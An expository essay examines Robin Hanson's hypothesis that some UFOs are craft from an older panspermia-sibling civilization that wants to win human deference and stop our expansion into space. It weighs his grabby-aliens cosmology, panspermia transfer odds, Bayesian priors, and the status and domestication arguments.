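# Robin Hanson's hypothesis that UFOs are aliens domesticating humanity

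## What Hanson proposes

A UFO, or UAP, is an object or light in the sky, the sea or space that its observers could not identify. The economist Robin Hanson has spent several years asking what aliens would most likely be doing here if some UFOs were their craft. His answer is that they would belong to an older civilization that shares our biological origin, and would have come to stop us from colonizing space. They would hope to win our compliance by getting us to look up to them, roughly the way people have domesticated other animals.

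Hanson is an associate professor at George Mason University with master's degrees in physics and philosophy, according to his author biography on Google Play. He worked on distant aliens before he worked on UFOs. According to his university home page, he coined the phrase "the Great Filter" for whatever stands between dead matter and a civilization that expands visibly through space. In *UFOs – What The Hell?* (2021), an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says his research on the origin of life and the future of the universe led him to browse UFO reports, which his physics teachers had taught him to dismiss. He found the evidence in them much stronger than the evidence for ghosts or telepathy.

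Hanson uses two terms from that research throughout his writing on the subject. A grabby civilization expands fast, visibly changes the space it holds, and prevents new civilizations from arising there. A quiet civilization does not expand, or does not visibly change its surroundings. We ought to notice grabby aliens, as Hanson told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2022, while any number of quiet ones could exist without our knowing. Visitors in UFOs would be an odd case because they could travel between stars, which is much of what a civilization needs to be grabby, yet they would have to count as quiet, since nothing in the sky looks altered.

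### Two questions and one story

In *What The Hell?*, Hanson tries to answer two questions. The first is why advanced aliens would be here now, in a vast universe that looks dead everywhere. The second is why, if they did come, they would behave as UFOs seem to, silent and elusive but still noticeable.

His story answers both. Life began long ago, through a very rare event, on a planet he calls Eden. A rock knocked off Eden carried simple life to the crowded stellar nursery where our sun and its neighbors were forming, and life spread among the young planets there, a process called panspermia. The stars then drifted apart. On one of these "panspermia siblings" of Earth, a civilization arose perhaps a hundred million years before ours. It forbade its own members to colonize and visibly remake space, and it has enforced that rule ever since, which is why the galaxy still looks untouched. It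 made an exception for expeditions to sibling planets with life, because a new civilization there might break the rule. The expedition to Earth would rather persuade us than destroy us. Social animals have status hierarchies, in which lower members defer to higher ones and imitate them, so the visitors are trying to settle at the top of ours by staying nearby peacefully and displaying astonishing abilities. They don't talk to us because almost anything they told us about themselves might give us a reason to hate them. Once we are convinced that they exist, we are supposed to work out the rule for ourselves and go along with it. If we don't, they will step in.

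In Hanson's account, the aliens are silent but deliberately just visible. He writes in *Our Alien Stalkers* (2023) that they could have remained completely invisible or made themselves very obvious, but chose a third way, at the edge of our vision. Aliens who stayed hidden would leave no sightings to explain and could hardly impress anyone. Popular summaries tend to present the aliens as hiding. The blurb for Hanson's May 2025 interview on *Bialik Breakdown*, for instance, describes extraterrestrials "silently observing us". An August 2023 summary on the blog Qualia Computing is closer to his meaning, describing the UFOs as "making credible displays of high status".

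Hanson illustrates this with a short, eerie story, also in *Our Alien Stalkers*. Sam Quirk, aged ten, is in a bathroom stall at a rest stop when a quiet voice from the next stall tells him to ask his parents about "royal propriety". When he is able to look, the stall is empty. His parents turn grave and explain that they have had such reminders about once a decade all their lives. The family descends from a rich and very secretive royal line, whose representative once told Sam's great-grandfather that none of the family must ever appear in the public eye, and hinted at dire consequences. The family has always complied, although as far as anyone knows, the royals have never done anything for them.

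The shared descent stands for panspermia, the ban on publicity for the no-expansion rule, and the whispers for UFO sightings. The allegory differs from the hypothesis in one respect, because somebody explained the rule to Sam's family and threatened them, whereas Hanson's aliens try to win our admiration and leave us to guess the rule. The allegory therefore conveys the menace better than it conveys the aliens' effort to be admired.

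### How the story took shape

Hanson published the post *Non-UFO Local Alien Clues* on 9 May 2020 in response to the Pentagon's release of three Navy videos and to two fellow social scientists, Tyler Cowen and Alexander Wendt, who had urged people to take alien visits more seriously. He complained that he could find no serious analysis of how such aliens would behave. His best guess at the time was that they would be travelers who pass by occasionally, care little about us, and get noticed by accident, which is nearly the opposite of his later hypothesis.

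*Explaining Stylized UFO Facts* (30 March 2021) already included the sibling planet and the no-expansion rule, but its aliens had no plan to charm humans. Hanson attributed their strange behavior to bureaucratic decay. He reasoned that a world government unchallenged for millions of years would have grown rigid and wasteful, so its officials near Earth might be following an ancient script of prodding humans with beams from orbit, watching how they react, and sending positive reports home.

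Hanson introduced status in *UFOs and Status* (4 June 2021), where he suggested that the craft brush off human attacks the way an adult deflects a toddler, and that refusing to talk to someone is the ultimate put-down. In that post, the aliens' silence is mostly a snub. Twenty days later, in *What The Hell?*, he made it part of a strategy for earning our deference. He kept the decay in a smaller role, as one reason why a distant government would want a plan simple enough to approve in advance.

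That essay mentions status ladders among social animals and compares our likely attitude toward the visitors with the way ancient people regarded gods and rulers, but it does not mention domestication. Hanson makes the comparison with domesticated animals explicit in *Our Alien Stalkers* (6 May 2023), where he writes that humans have domesticated other species, and themselves, by taking the top place in their status hierarchies. This changes the hypothesis, because people can come to revere a ruler for reasons of their own, while one species domesticates another to serve its own purposes. It also commits Hanson to a factual claim about how domestication works.

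A later post, *Explaining All The Weird UFO Aliens*, extends the argument to visitors who don't come from outer space. People who discuss UFOs often invoke an octopus-like civilization in the deep ocean, time travelers from the future, or visitors from other dimensions. Hanson keeps only what these ideas share with ordinary aliens, which is some other place from which "they" can reach us, though we cannot yet reach them. The universe is 14 billion years old, and he finds it hard to imagine a common cause that would have raised both civilizations within the last hundred thousand years, so he takes them to be at least millions of years ahead. In that time a tiny fraction of them could have colonized and rearranged the whole galaxy, but nobody has. Hanson concludes that either no part of their civilization has the slightest wish to expand, or they enforce a rule against it. Some humans clearly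 do wish to expand, which gives the visitors a reason to come. Since they have neither destroyed nor conquered us, he infers that they would rather persuade us.

One commenter on that post objected that people have no anti-colonization rule about ants, yet to many ants we must look like powerful beings with no interest in disturbing them. This doesn't quite answer the argument, because people pave over anthills whenever they want the land, and Hanson needs to explain why the galaxy is untouched, which is much stranger than humanity being left undisturbed.

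The assumption about timing is less secure. Time travelers might be our own descendants, in which case the common cause is humanity itself, and we can't infer that the visitors are millions of years ahead of us. Extending the story to time travelers and creatures from other dimensions also doesn't make either more likely. In May 2021 Hanson had written that time travel seems impossible without extreme physics and that creatures from other dimensions seem even crazier. The later post does show that his story has two independent parts, so a reader can accept panspermia as the reason the aliens are nearby without accepting the pursuit of status as the reason for their behavior, or the reverse.

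### Aliens against the other explanations

Aliens also have to compete with duller accounts of the same sightings. Hanson, in *UFOs Show Govt. Competence As Either Surprisingly High Or Low* (2021), a post of 5 May, sorted the explanations into four categories:

- Honest mistakes, which include misread familiar objects, delusions, and natural phenomena that nobody yet understands.
- Secret human technology, meaning craft that some government is testing or using and that far exceed anything it admits to having.
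- Hoaxes and lies, whether from scattered pranksters or from one large organization.
- Aliens, a category in which he also put hidden advanced societies on Earth, time travelers and anything weirder.

Hanson takes it as obvious that honest mistakes explain most sightings, and the dispute is over the few that are hardest to explain. Later, in *My Awkward Inference* (29 April 2023), he changed one division between his categories, putting all secret groups on Earth in one category and only groups from beyond Earth in the last.

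To compare such explanations Hanson uses Bayesian reasoning, which needs two numbers for each. The prior is the probability you give a hypothesis before you weigh the evidence in question. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Divide the likelihood under one hypothesis by the likelihood under another and you have the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is on the one than on the other. The rule for combining them is

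posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the chance of a fire in your kitchen on any given evening is 1 in 10,000, which is the prior. Your smoke alarm sounds in 90 percent of fires, and burnt toast sets it off on 1 percent of evenings without one, so the likelihood ratio is 90. When the alarm sounds, the odds of a fire rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 110, so the alarm is good evidence of a fire, but burnt toast is still the more likely cause.

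Each of the four categories has two numbers, and of these eight, Hanson estimated only the prior for aliens in *On UFOs-As-Aliens Priors*, posted on 8 June 2021. He put it at no less than 1 in 1,000. At that minimum, the hardest cases would have to be about a thousand times more probable given aliens than given everything else for aliens to be as likely as not. The ratio depends heavily on the rival explanation. A report from several sober witnesses that a solid object made an impossible turn may be far more probable given aliens than given an honest mistake. But a well-funded hoaxer who wanted people to believe in aliens would aim to produce the same report, so the ratio of aliens to hoax could be close to 1.

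### Three claims that readers run together

Hanson's critics and admirers often argue past each other because he makes two claims in this area and hovers over a third.

*What The Hell?* claims that the story isn't crazy, a position Hanson has held since June 2021. He wrote there that he was not asserting the story as fact, and that the idea that UFOs are aliens is no crazier than ball lightning, which most scientists accept. This is a low standard, which a story meets if it is coherent and contradicts nothing we know.

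Hanson says his hypothesis is the best version of the alien explanation, both in *Our Alien Stalkers*, where he calls it the most likely scenario he can find, and in his later post on weirder visitors. Readers can agree and still be unconvinced about UFOs. One commenter on the later post thanked him for crafting the most plausible alien theory, but found it so implausible that it confirmed an earlier dismissal of the whole idea. Another, under a 2025 post, said the sibling story had raised their probability estimate about a hundredfold, to a figure still well below 1 percent. A third commenter proposed that the aliens may have died out long ago and left robot probes with simple instructions to observe and avoid contact. That version doesn't need a rule against expansion or a campaign for our respect, but it does need a civilization that mastered interstellar travel and then perished before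 any part of it spread.

Hanson has not claimed that some UFOs are aliens, though this is the claim people most often attribute to him. At the end of May 2021 he made a bet with his friend Bryan Caplan, also an economist. Hanson paid $10 up front, and Caplan owes him $10,000, growing at 5 percent a year, if Caplan ever becomes convinced that aliens have visited Earth in their lifetimes. Announcing the terms in *Alien Bet*, Caplan wrote that Hanson "doubts that aliens are visiting Earth right now". At those stakes Hanson needs only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning to break even, so the bet is consistent with considerable doubt. It is harder to reconcile with his post of 5 May, in which he could not decide whether aliens or a centrally organized hoax better explained the hardest cases.

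Hanson has since become less inclined to explain UFO reports as errors. In 2020 he thought error was probably the most likely explanation even of the puzzling reports. In *My Awkward Inference* he felt obliged to put "substantial weight" on real devices from secret groups, on Earth or beyond it, though a week later he reminded readers that he does not claim any UFOs are aliens. By 2025, according to readers who disputed his numbers, he gave less than a 20 percent chance that all UFO reports are illusions, delusions or mistakes, and about a two-thirds chance that there has been a decades-long official deception. The second figure covers both governments that hide real visitors and governments that fake them, so it does not measure his confidence in aliens.

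## The argument from cosmology: grabby aliens and panspermia siblings

Hanson's case for taking alien visitors seriously begins with distant aliens. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) fits a statistical model of grabby civilizations to a few facts about our situation. The model implies that civilizations like ours are extremely rare, and any explanation of alien visitors must be consistent with that rarity.

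### Why humans look early

The model starts from an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Life has to pass through a series of transitions to produce a technological civilization. Some are easy and usually happen long before the planet stops being habitable. Others, called hard steps, take much longer on average than the planet stays habitable, so most planets never get past them.

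Suppose there is only one hard step, with an average waiting time of a. The chance of completing it within a much shorter time t is about t/a. With two hard steps, both must happen within t and in the right order, which has a chance of about t²/(2a₁a₂). Each further step adds another factor of t, so for n hard steps

chance of finishing by time t ∝ tⁿ.

With six hard steps, a planet that has twice as much time is 64 times as likely to complete them all. Cancer researchers have used the same model since the 1950s, because a cell usually turns cancerous only after collecting several unlikely mutations.

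Hanson and colleagues estimate n, the number of hard steps, from Earth's history. On the rare planets where life completes every hard step, each step takes about the same time on average, however difficult it is, and about the same amount of time remains after the last one. Earth's habitable period lasts about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years into it, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left. The first interval suggests about twelve hard steps and the second about four. They use six as a middle estimate and consider three to twelve plausible.

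About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times longer. If their planets can host advanced life, the power law makes it far more likely to arise there than around shorter-lived stars, and nearly all civilizations should appear in the far future. By the paper's calculation, more than 99 percent of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

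You could avoid the puzzle by supposing that planets around small, long-lived stars are barren, perhaps because of the stars' violent flares. Hanson and colleagues answer that this works only if advanced life has to develop much as it did on Earth. Ocean worlds, for example, would escape most of the proposed problems.

### A deadline and an empty sky

Humanity appeared early compared with the lifetimes of stars, but Hanson and his coauthors argue that it did not appear early compared with a nearer deadline. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, any civilization that finds itself in empty space must have arisen before they got there.

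In the model, grabby civilizations already control a third to a half of the universe by the time a typical new one begins, yet we see none of them. A selection effect explains why. If a civilization expands at close to the speed of light, its frontier arrives soon after the first light that shows it. Nearly everywhere that it could be seen, it has already arrived and prevented anyone like us from arising. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his blog post about the model *Once we can see them, it's too late*.

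The model has only three parameters, and a different observation fixes each one.

| Parameter | Observation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hard steps | Timing of events in Earth's history | About 6 |
| Rate at which grabby civilizations begin | Today's date, taken as a typical starting date | About one per million galaxies |
| Speed of expansion | No visibly altered regions in our sky | At least about half the speed of light |

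If our descendants expand too, they should meet grabby aliens in between 200 million and 2 billion years. Hanson rounds this to a billion years in his October 2022 post *An Alien War Nightmare*.

### Doubts about the model

The deadline solves a puzzle that exists only if there are hard steps. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose that there may be none. On their account, the early Earth could not support complex cells or animals, and each became possible only after slow geological change made the planet habitable for it. A transition that seems to have happened only once also need not have been improbable. If they are right, a planet that lasts a hundred times longer is not enormously more likely to produce intelligent life, and the date we appeared needs no special explanation. They offer their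 account as a testable alternative and say they have not falsified the hard-steps model.

*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the older view. It acknowledges that slow environmental change could account for our late arrival on Earth, but argues that hard steps also explain why we see nobody else, since only a few lucky planets would ever produce intelligence. This seems to be a real advantage, but we can't tell from the silence whether there were two hard steps or ten, and the earliness puzzle depends heavily on the number.

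The speed estimate assumes that we would notice a grabby civilization's territory. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread while leaving only a faint signature, in which case an empty-looking sky would rule out only conspicuous expansion. Hanson and colleagues similarly write that if the changes a civilization makes to its territory are subtle, the expansion speed could be lower, and astronomers might find faint circular borders across the sky.

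### Why visitors are a puzzle

If the model is roughly right, alien visitors are hard to explain. They can't be from a grabby civilization, because it would have visibly changed the sky, and the paper rejects the "zoo hypothesis", in which aliens control our surroundings but keep us from noticing.

An unrelated quiet civilization should be very far away. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect another civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if more than ten thousand stay quiet for every one that turns grabby. To expect one that is active now, the ratio must exceed ten million, if each lasts a million years. Hanson doesn't think such ratios are impossible, and they are favored by the self-indication assumption, which favors theories on which more observers are in our situation. S. Jay Olson, in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020),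 found that this assumption gives more optimistic estimates of expanding civilizations than the main alternative, but called it a strong assumption. Such high ratios would also be a problem for Hanson's story, because if fewer than one civilization in ten thousand ever turns grabby, we would be very unlikely to do so even if no visitors came to stop us.

Hanson avoids this problem by supposing that aliens are rare but clustered. One extraordinarily unlikely origin of life could produce several inhabited planets near each other, such as those of the panspermia siblings, while leaving the rest of the sky empty. In *Our Alien Stalkers* he dates the start of life on Eden to about 9 billion years ago, its arrival among the roughly 1,000 newborn stars of the Sun's nursery to about 5 billion years ago, and the sibling civilization to more than 100 million years ago.

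### Did life have a head start?

Panspermia adds an unlikely journey to the history of life, so it might seem to make that history less probable. Hanson argues that it could do the opposite, because it gives evolution more time. In *Searching For Eden*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares the two possibilities roughly like this:

odds of Eden over Earth alone = R × 2ᴺ × chance that life gets from Eden to another suitable planet.

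N is the number of hard steps that take repeated tries. A second planet roughly doubles the time available, which multiplies the chance of completing them all by 2ᴺ. R is the number of places that could host hardy single-celled life for each place that could host fragile animals. Eden only had to produce microbes tough enough to travel, so it could have been much harsher than Earth. If life reached one star in a nursery and then spread to many, the odds would multiply again.

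In *Four Cases for Panspermia*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson takes N, the number of hard steps, to be twelve, with six on Earth and six on Eden. This gives a factor of 2¹², or 4,096. But he gets the six extra steps by assuming that Eden existed. If life needed only the six steps that Earth's history suggests, the factor is 64. If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, the factor disappears.

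He also points out that the earliest known life was already very complex, as though it had been evolving for some time, and that the Sun's stellar nursery seems to have been large, which would make it a bigger target for panspermia. His last argument in that post is the UFO reports. They can count as evidence that panspermia happened, but using them to raise the prior for aliens as well would count them twice.

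### Can rocks carry life between stars?

The formula still needs a probability of transfer, which astronomers estimate to be very low. In *Natural Lithopanspermia to Earth*, Turyshev (2026) examines each stage of the journey for living cells inside a rock. The cells must survive the impact that launches the rock, the rock must escape its star, and the cells must then survive radiation and entry into the new planet's atmosphere. A rock from another star must also approach the Sun at less than about 4 kilometers per second to have much chance of capture, and most approach much faster. On a journey of 100 million years, the cells would need far more than a meter of rock as shielding.

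Turyshev takes the size of the effect from *Transfer of Rocks between Planetary Systems* (2022), in which Adams and Napier estimate the expected number of times that life from elsewhere seeded Earth. Their estimate is about 3 in 100,000 while the Sun was in its birth cluster, and about 5 in 10 billion from the wider galaxy afterward. Both figures must still be multiplied by the chance that the life takes hold. If life could not have started on another planet before the cluster broke up, the first figure falls to about 1 in a billion.

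Hanson's story avoids that last problem, since life on Eden had billions of years to get started. But it requires life to travel first from an older star to the nursery, and rocks are much less likely to pass between unrelated stars than between neighbors in a cluster. *Chaotic exchange of solid material between planetary systems* (2012) cites an estimate that the stars in the Sun's cluster exchanged about 100 sizable rocks, within a factor of 100 either way, compared with about one hundred-millionth of a rock between stars in the wider galaxy.

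Hanson wrote in *Pondering Panspermia*, on Overcoming Bias, that direct travel from star to star "doesn't look good". He prefers a route where Eden's star passes close to a giant gas cloud, life-bearing dust drifts into the cloud, and the cloud later becomes a stellar nursery. That might be easier than direct travel, but he gives no rate for it, and in *Searching For Eden* he says only that the effect of such clouds seems worth analyzing.

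Turyshev also reports a separate, optimistic upper limit of about 1 in 100,000 on the chance that life from another star seeded Earth before the earliest signs of life here. This is the closest available figure for Hanson's first journey. If we put it into his formula and leave R at 1, a factor of 4,096 would raise the odds for Eden to about 1 in 24, while a factor of 64 would raise them only to about 1 in 1,600. So a head start might largely make up for the difficulty of the journey, but only if there were many hard steps. A large R would also help, though nobody knows how large it is.

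The second journey is also difficult. Adams and Spergel found in *Lithopanspermia in Star Forming Clusters* that nearly all the planetary systems in a cluster share rocks, but only about one captured rock in 10,000 hits a rocky planet. Under favorable conditions, they expect between 0.001 and 1.6 successful transfers of life per cluster. Hanson's hypothesis requires life to have reached Earth and at least one sibling, and in his fuller version it reached many stars out of a thousand.

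Finding life near one of the Sun's sibling stars would strongly support the scenario, and Hanson says these stars still have a recognizable signature. But they have had almost 5 billion years to drift apart, and looking like the Sun is not enough to identify one. Solar twins, for example, closely resemble the Sun but may have been born elsewhere. *Solar twins in Gaia DR3 GSP-Spec II* (2026) uses data from the Gaia space telescope to study their ages and how the Sun has moved through the galaxy.

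### One rule for 100 million years

A sibling civilization would solve the problem of distance, but even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years. To explain why the aliens haven't spread across it, Hanson has to assume that they have a rule against expansion and that someone enforces it.

In *Explaining Stylized UFO Facts*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that it is natural for a civilization to develop a single government. Human organizations have been growing larger for centuries, and a government that covers one star system can watch almost everything in it and threaten anyone who disobeys. Once independent colonies around other stars can grow as fast as the home system, that control becomes very hard to establish or keep, so a government that wants to last has a reason to ban colonies before they exist. Its citizens may also support the ban on moral or environmental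 grounds, and its leaders may want to protect their own position.

This fits the grabby-aliens paper better than it first appears to. In the paper's account, civilizations are likely to spread because coordination across huge distances is difficult and groups that expand tend to outgrow those that don't. The alien government in Hanson's hypothesis avoids the difficulty by keeping nearly everyone at home. He supposes that it tightly controls its expeditions to sibling planets for the same reason.

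But the ban has to succeed every time. Hanson admits in *Our Alien Stalkers* that "one tiny successful rebel" could have ended it. If the risk of a successful escape is constant, successful escapes must average no more than one every 43 million years for the ban to have even a 10 percent chance of lasting 100 million years. The risk might fall as the government gets better at surveillance, or the government might catch some rebels after they leave. But Hanson expects the government to decay, which should make escapes easier.

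The enforcers could also be tempted to expand. In *Beware General Visible Prey*, a 2015 post, Hanson considered aliens who send out self-copying machines to destroy any new civilization. He thought this arrangement was unstable because the enforcers would sometimes do better by switching to rapid growth in the space they controlled. The sibling government is less aggressive, but it would face the same temptation for 100 million years.

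The grabby aliens model treats today's date as a typical starting date for a grabby civilization because our descendants might become one. The model led Hanson to propose an alien government that suppresses expansion, but such a government might seem to undermine the model, since its visitors might make our expansion impossible. In answer to the general worry that we might never expand, Hanson and colleagues argue that our date would still be informative. Similarly, if you can tell that you could jump 1.3 meters on a strange planet, you have learned something about its gravity even if you never jump.

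One government that suppresses expansion in one galaxy makes little difference to the grabby aliens model. A sibling that arose 100 million years before us would move the relevant date by less than 1 percent of the age of the universe, and grabby civilizations elsewhere would still impose the deadline. Common suppression would weaken the model, because few civilizations would then turn grabby, the deadline would move further into the future, and humans would look surprisingly early again. The empty sky would also be weaker evidence of fast expansion. Hanson can rely on both arguments only if such governments are likely enough to matter but not so common that they stop nearly every civilization from expanding.

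### The four-step prior

Hanson turns the story into a number by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. He gives each a value of at least 10 percent:

1. Panspermia seeded Earth while the Sun was still in its nursery.
2. A sibling star produced a long-lived advanced civilization well before now.
3. That civilization stopped itself from expanding, wanted to stop its siblings too, and came here long ago to wait.
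4. While waiting, it causes or allows encounters like those in UFO reports.

Multiplying the four minimums of 10 percent gives 1 in 10,000, but published versions of the post differ on the prior. In Arjun Panickssery's copy in *Our Future*, a collection of Hanson's posts, Hanson reasons that most of the probability lies above these minimums and twice gives the prior as at least 1 in 1,000. The current page on Overcoming Bias has the same reasoning but gives 1 in 10,000 in both places, with no note of a change. The higher number fits the reasoning better, since 1 in 10,000 is the product of the minimums.

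The difference matters less than it seems to, because small changes in the probability of each step greatly change the product. The prior is about 1 in 1,000 if each step has an 18 percent chance, and 1 in 100 million if each has a 1 percent chance.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify the lower figure. If you think there is a one in five chance that civilizations like the one in step 3 behave that way half the time, the step's probability is at least 10 percent, even if you think it nearly impossible otherwise. This reasonably supports a 10 percent minimum for step 3, where there is hardly any evidence. Whether step 4 deserves as much depends on what aliens would want from us.

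Of the four steps, astronomers have estimated only the first. If the odds for Eden calculated above replace the 10 percent for that step, and the other three stay at 10 percent, the prior is about 1 in 24,000 with twelve hard steps and about 1 in 1.6 million with six. These figures are rough, but they show that the 10 percent minimum for panspermia needs an argument that Hanson has not yet supplied. In *Four Cases for Panspermia* he concedes that the rarity of successful transfers is "a pretty strong counter-argument".

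The second step conflicts with his use of Earth's history. He says it requires most of the difficult evolution to have happened on Eden. But the factor of 4,096 assumes six hard steps were still to come on Earth, and every sibling would have faced similar obstacles. Suppose each remaining step had a 1 in 10 chance of happening in time. A planet would then have less than a one in a million chance of completing all six, and a thousand siblings would probably produce no civilization. If only one hard step remained, about a hundred of them would succeed. Hanson can make a sibling civilization likely by moving the hard steps to Eden, but then he has to explain why Earth's history looks as if it had about six of its own.

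### Vinding's higher estimate

Hanson's scenario is only one way aliens could have come to be near Earth, and a low probability for it does not rule out the others. The philosopher Magnus Vinding combines several in *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* He gives about a 10 percent chance that at least one advanced civilization could have reached us by now, and about a 10 percent chance that such a civilization would have a presence here. Multiplying the two gives a prior of about 1 percent for aliens near Earth. That is at least ten times either version of Hanson's minimum, but Vinding's estimate does not require the aliens to behave like UFOs.

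Panspermia siblings are one possibility Hanson considers. Our galaxy might also be unusually good for life, perhaps because it is rich in the organic compounds life needs. Or the visitors could come from another galaxy and have no connection to us. If there were one advanced civilization in each region 300 million light-years in radius, one could have reached us already, while the light now reaching us from where most of the others are would have left too early to show them.

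Vinding also doubts that enforcing a rule is the most likely motive. He thinks aliens would more plausibly come to gather information, because another example of evolving life would help them predict what other civilizations are like. If they didn't want to disturb what they were studying, they would have a reason to stay mostly out of sight. That could explain why they leave us alone, but not why they haven't visibly settled the galaxy. To explain that, Vinding has to assume that civilizations expand quietly or have not yet had time to make changes we could see.

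Hanson then asks what we should think if there were no unusual UFOs. He gives aliens near Earth a 10 percent chance of leaving no trace, which lowers his estimate from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. The calculation is sound, but both original 10 percent figures are loose guesses, as he says himself, and he accepts that someone could defend a prior a few orders of magnitude lower. His stronger point is that a reasonable person can't put the probability at zero. To be 99.99 percent sure that no aliens are nearby, you would have to be confident that every one of these routes fails, and for most of them nobody has a calculation as discouraging as the one for rocks.

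## The argument from social behavior: status, domestication and silence

If a sibling civilization did reach Earth, it could have stayed out of sight, introduced itself, or wiped us out. None of these would produce decades of half-seen objects without contact. Hanson finds a motive for this behavior in the way social animals treat rank.

### From the rule to the displays

Hanson argues that the visitors could have destroyed or conquered us but haven't, and infers that they would rather persuade us to obey their rule against expansion. In his account, they expect peaceful displays to win our deference and expect us to work out the rule from the untouched galaxy and adopt it, but they keep force in reserve.

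But the aliens' restraint has other explanations. They might be indifferent to us, or waiting to see whether we become dangerous. In his June 2021 essay on Overcoming Bias, Hanson supposes that they value something about us that doesn't depend on their influence, and so want us to comply voluntarily. This fits badly with the rest of their supposed plan, because people who revered the aliens would no longer be free of their influence, and aliens who prized our independence would do better to stay hidden until we were about to launch starships.

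We also probably would not guess the right rule. People tend to imitate what they can see, and they would see a craft that has crossed interstellar space. The absence of alien construction elsewhere in the galaxy is a much less vivid example. Admirers might well conclude that the most impressive beings travel between stars, and try to do the same.

### Why they don't talk

The visitors have to be seen to gain status, so they can't hide completely. But talking to us might make us hate them. People take offense at other humans whose cultures differ slightly from their own, and we would ask aliens about their nature, history and plans. Refusing to answer only the awkward questions wouldn't help, because we would notice which subjects they avoided and guess why.

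The aliens' home government also prefers silence, because it can't supervise the expedition and fears that its representatives might "go native" and join us in colonizing space. A plan without conversation gives them little room to improvise. Out of the same caution, they show us only brief glimpses of simple shapes that accelerate violently and silently, do no harm, and give no clue to how they work or where their bases are.

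In *UFOs and Status*, Hanson treats the aliens' silence as a snub and compares it to diplomacy. Small nations are eager for talks with large ones because the meeting raises their standing, so refusing to meet someone places you far above them. In the reports he has read, UFOs usually deflect human attacks with ease, which he also interprets as a sign of much higher status. People submit to a much stronger attacker and fight back hard against an equal, but they can gently hold off someone far weaker.

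These two explanations for the aliens' silence are in tension. In one, the aliens keep quiet so that we won't hate them, but in the other they do it to snub us, and people tend to hate those who snub them. Hanson therefore has to assume that we would forgive aliens for treatment we would resent from other humans.

### The gods scenario and its polls

Hanson argues that we would defer to UFO aliens in *Would UFO Aliens Be Our Gods?*, a post from June 2021. He imagines that the world comes to agree that some UFOs are aliens, but they still appear only rarely and say nothing for a century or more. Ancient rulers and priests won obedience with fine clothes, buildings and parades. Hanson thinks we defer less today mainly because we know more about our leaders and doubt that gods exist, but we would know almost nothing about the aliens except that they were astonishing.

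People would start to copy the aliens' style, so silence, smooth surfaces and fuzzy lights would become fashionable. Governments that had lied about UFOs and academics who had dismissed them would lose standing. Everyone would gossip about what the aliens wanted, as employees do about a chief executive, and pretend they had wanted the same things all along. We would give more power to a world organization, slow our innovation and limit our expansion. Some people would resent the aliens, and politics might divide mainly over whether to support them.

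Hanson cites polls on whether people would find the silence insulting:

| Situation | Share who called it an insult |
|---|---|
| The United States ignores a small nation's request for a meeting | 81% |
| A human treats you as the aliens are treating us now | 52.3% |
| UFO aliens refuse to talk to us for another century | 36.6% |

Hanson thinks the low figure for aliens shows that we already grant them very high status. The gap between 81 and 36.6 percent exaggerates the effect, because the first question describes a formal request that gets no answer. A closer comparison, with a human who behaves like the aliens, gives a difference of about 16 points. Status is also only one possible explanation for that difference. We don't feel insulted when a whale ignores us, because we don't assume that it could hold a conversation or knows that we expect one.

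The polls are weak evidence. Hanson doesn't say how many people answered or who they were. He often runs polls on Twitter, where the respondents are mostly followers who chose to answer. The people who answered these polls were also guessing how they would feel about something that has never happened to them.

One result counts against Hanson's plan, though it may be weak evidence. When asked why UFO aliens would come here, 65.2 percent of respondents chose studying us as an independent example of how life evolves. Hanson remarks that this is a rather high-status motive. But if even his followers don't guess that the aliens have come to enforce a rule, the general public seems unlikely to. Hanson expects that people who believed the aliens came to study us would become more interested in studying other creatures, which would be of little use to a government worried about colonies.

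### The ancient bureaucracy

In *Explaining Stylized UFO Facts*, an earlier version of the argument, Hanson attributes the aliens' behavior to bureaucratic decay instead of a plan to win us over. He argues that organizations, like organisms and software, lose flexibility as they age, and that competition normally solves this problem by replacing them. A world government has no rivals to replace it. An alien world government's staff near Earth would depend on equipment from home, work under the supervision of political officers, and have little authority to make decisions.

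The aliens might poke us just because their procedures require it. Hanson compares them to drug regulators, who won't accept conclusions drawn from observation and insist on a proper experiment. Their beams would create glowing balls of air or what look like smooth surfaces, which could reflect radar, scorch the ground and make sounds. The aliens might be unable to understand our broadcasts, and might not even use language. One reader asked why aliens who can bring real craft into orbit would bother to project fake ones lower down.

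The two versions are compatible in one respect. A rigid government would want a simple plan, and it could have made this one before humans existed, since the plan assumes only that any new civilization would consist of social animals. But carrying it out takes skill, because the visitors have to remain visible enough to impress us and obscure enough to reveal nothing, even as we progress from observing with the naked eye to using radar and billions of cameras. Staff who can't understand our broadcasts or depart from ancient instructions would soon fail.

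The two versions also predict different behavior. If the sightings are a campaign, they should be impressive and should change when they fail to impress. If they are a routine, they should continue whether or not anyone is impressed, and they may well be noisy or leave burns. Hanson can combine the two versions, but his story would then explain both competent and incompetent behavior, so neither kind of behavior would be strong evidence for it.

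### Is this how domestication works?

Hanson's claim that humans domesticated animals by taking the top rank has some support. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond observed that most large domestic mammals descend from species that lived in herds with a clear ranking, and argued that people in effect took over the hierarchy. But this was one of six conditions he gave for domestication. The animals also had to eat food that people could supply, grow quickly and breed in captivity, and they could not be too dangerous or panic too easily.

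Rank also can't explain the genetic change that separates a domestic species from a wild one. In *The Domestication of Animals* (2012), the archaeologist Melinda Zeder describes three ways domestication began. The ancestors of dogs and cats came to human settlements for food. Hunters gradually became herders of animals such as sheep and goats. Later, people deliberately domesticated others, such as horses. Animals that tolerated people left more offspring, and in most cases people came to control what they ate, where they lived and which of them bred.

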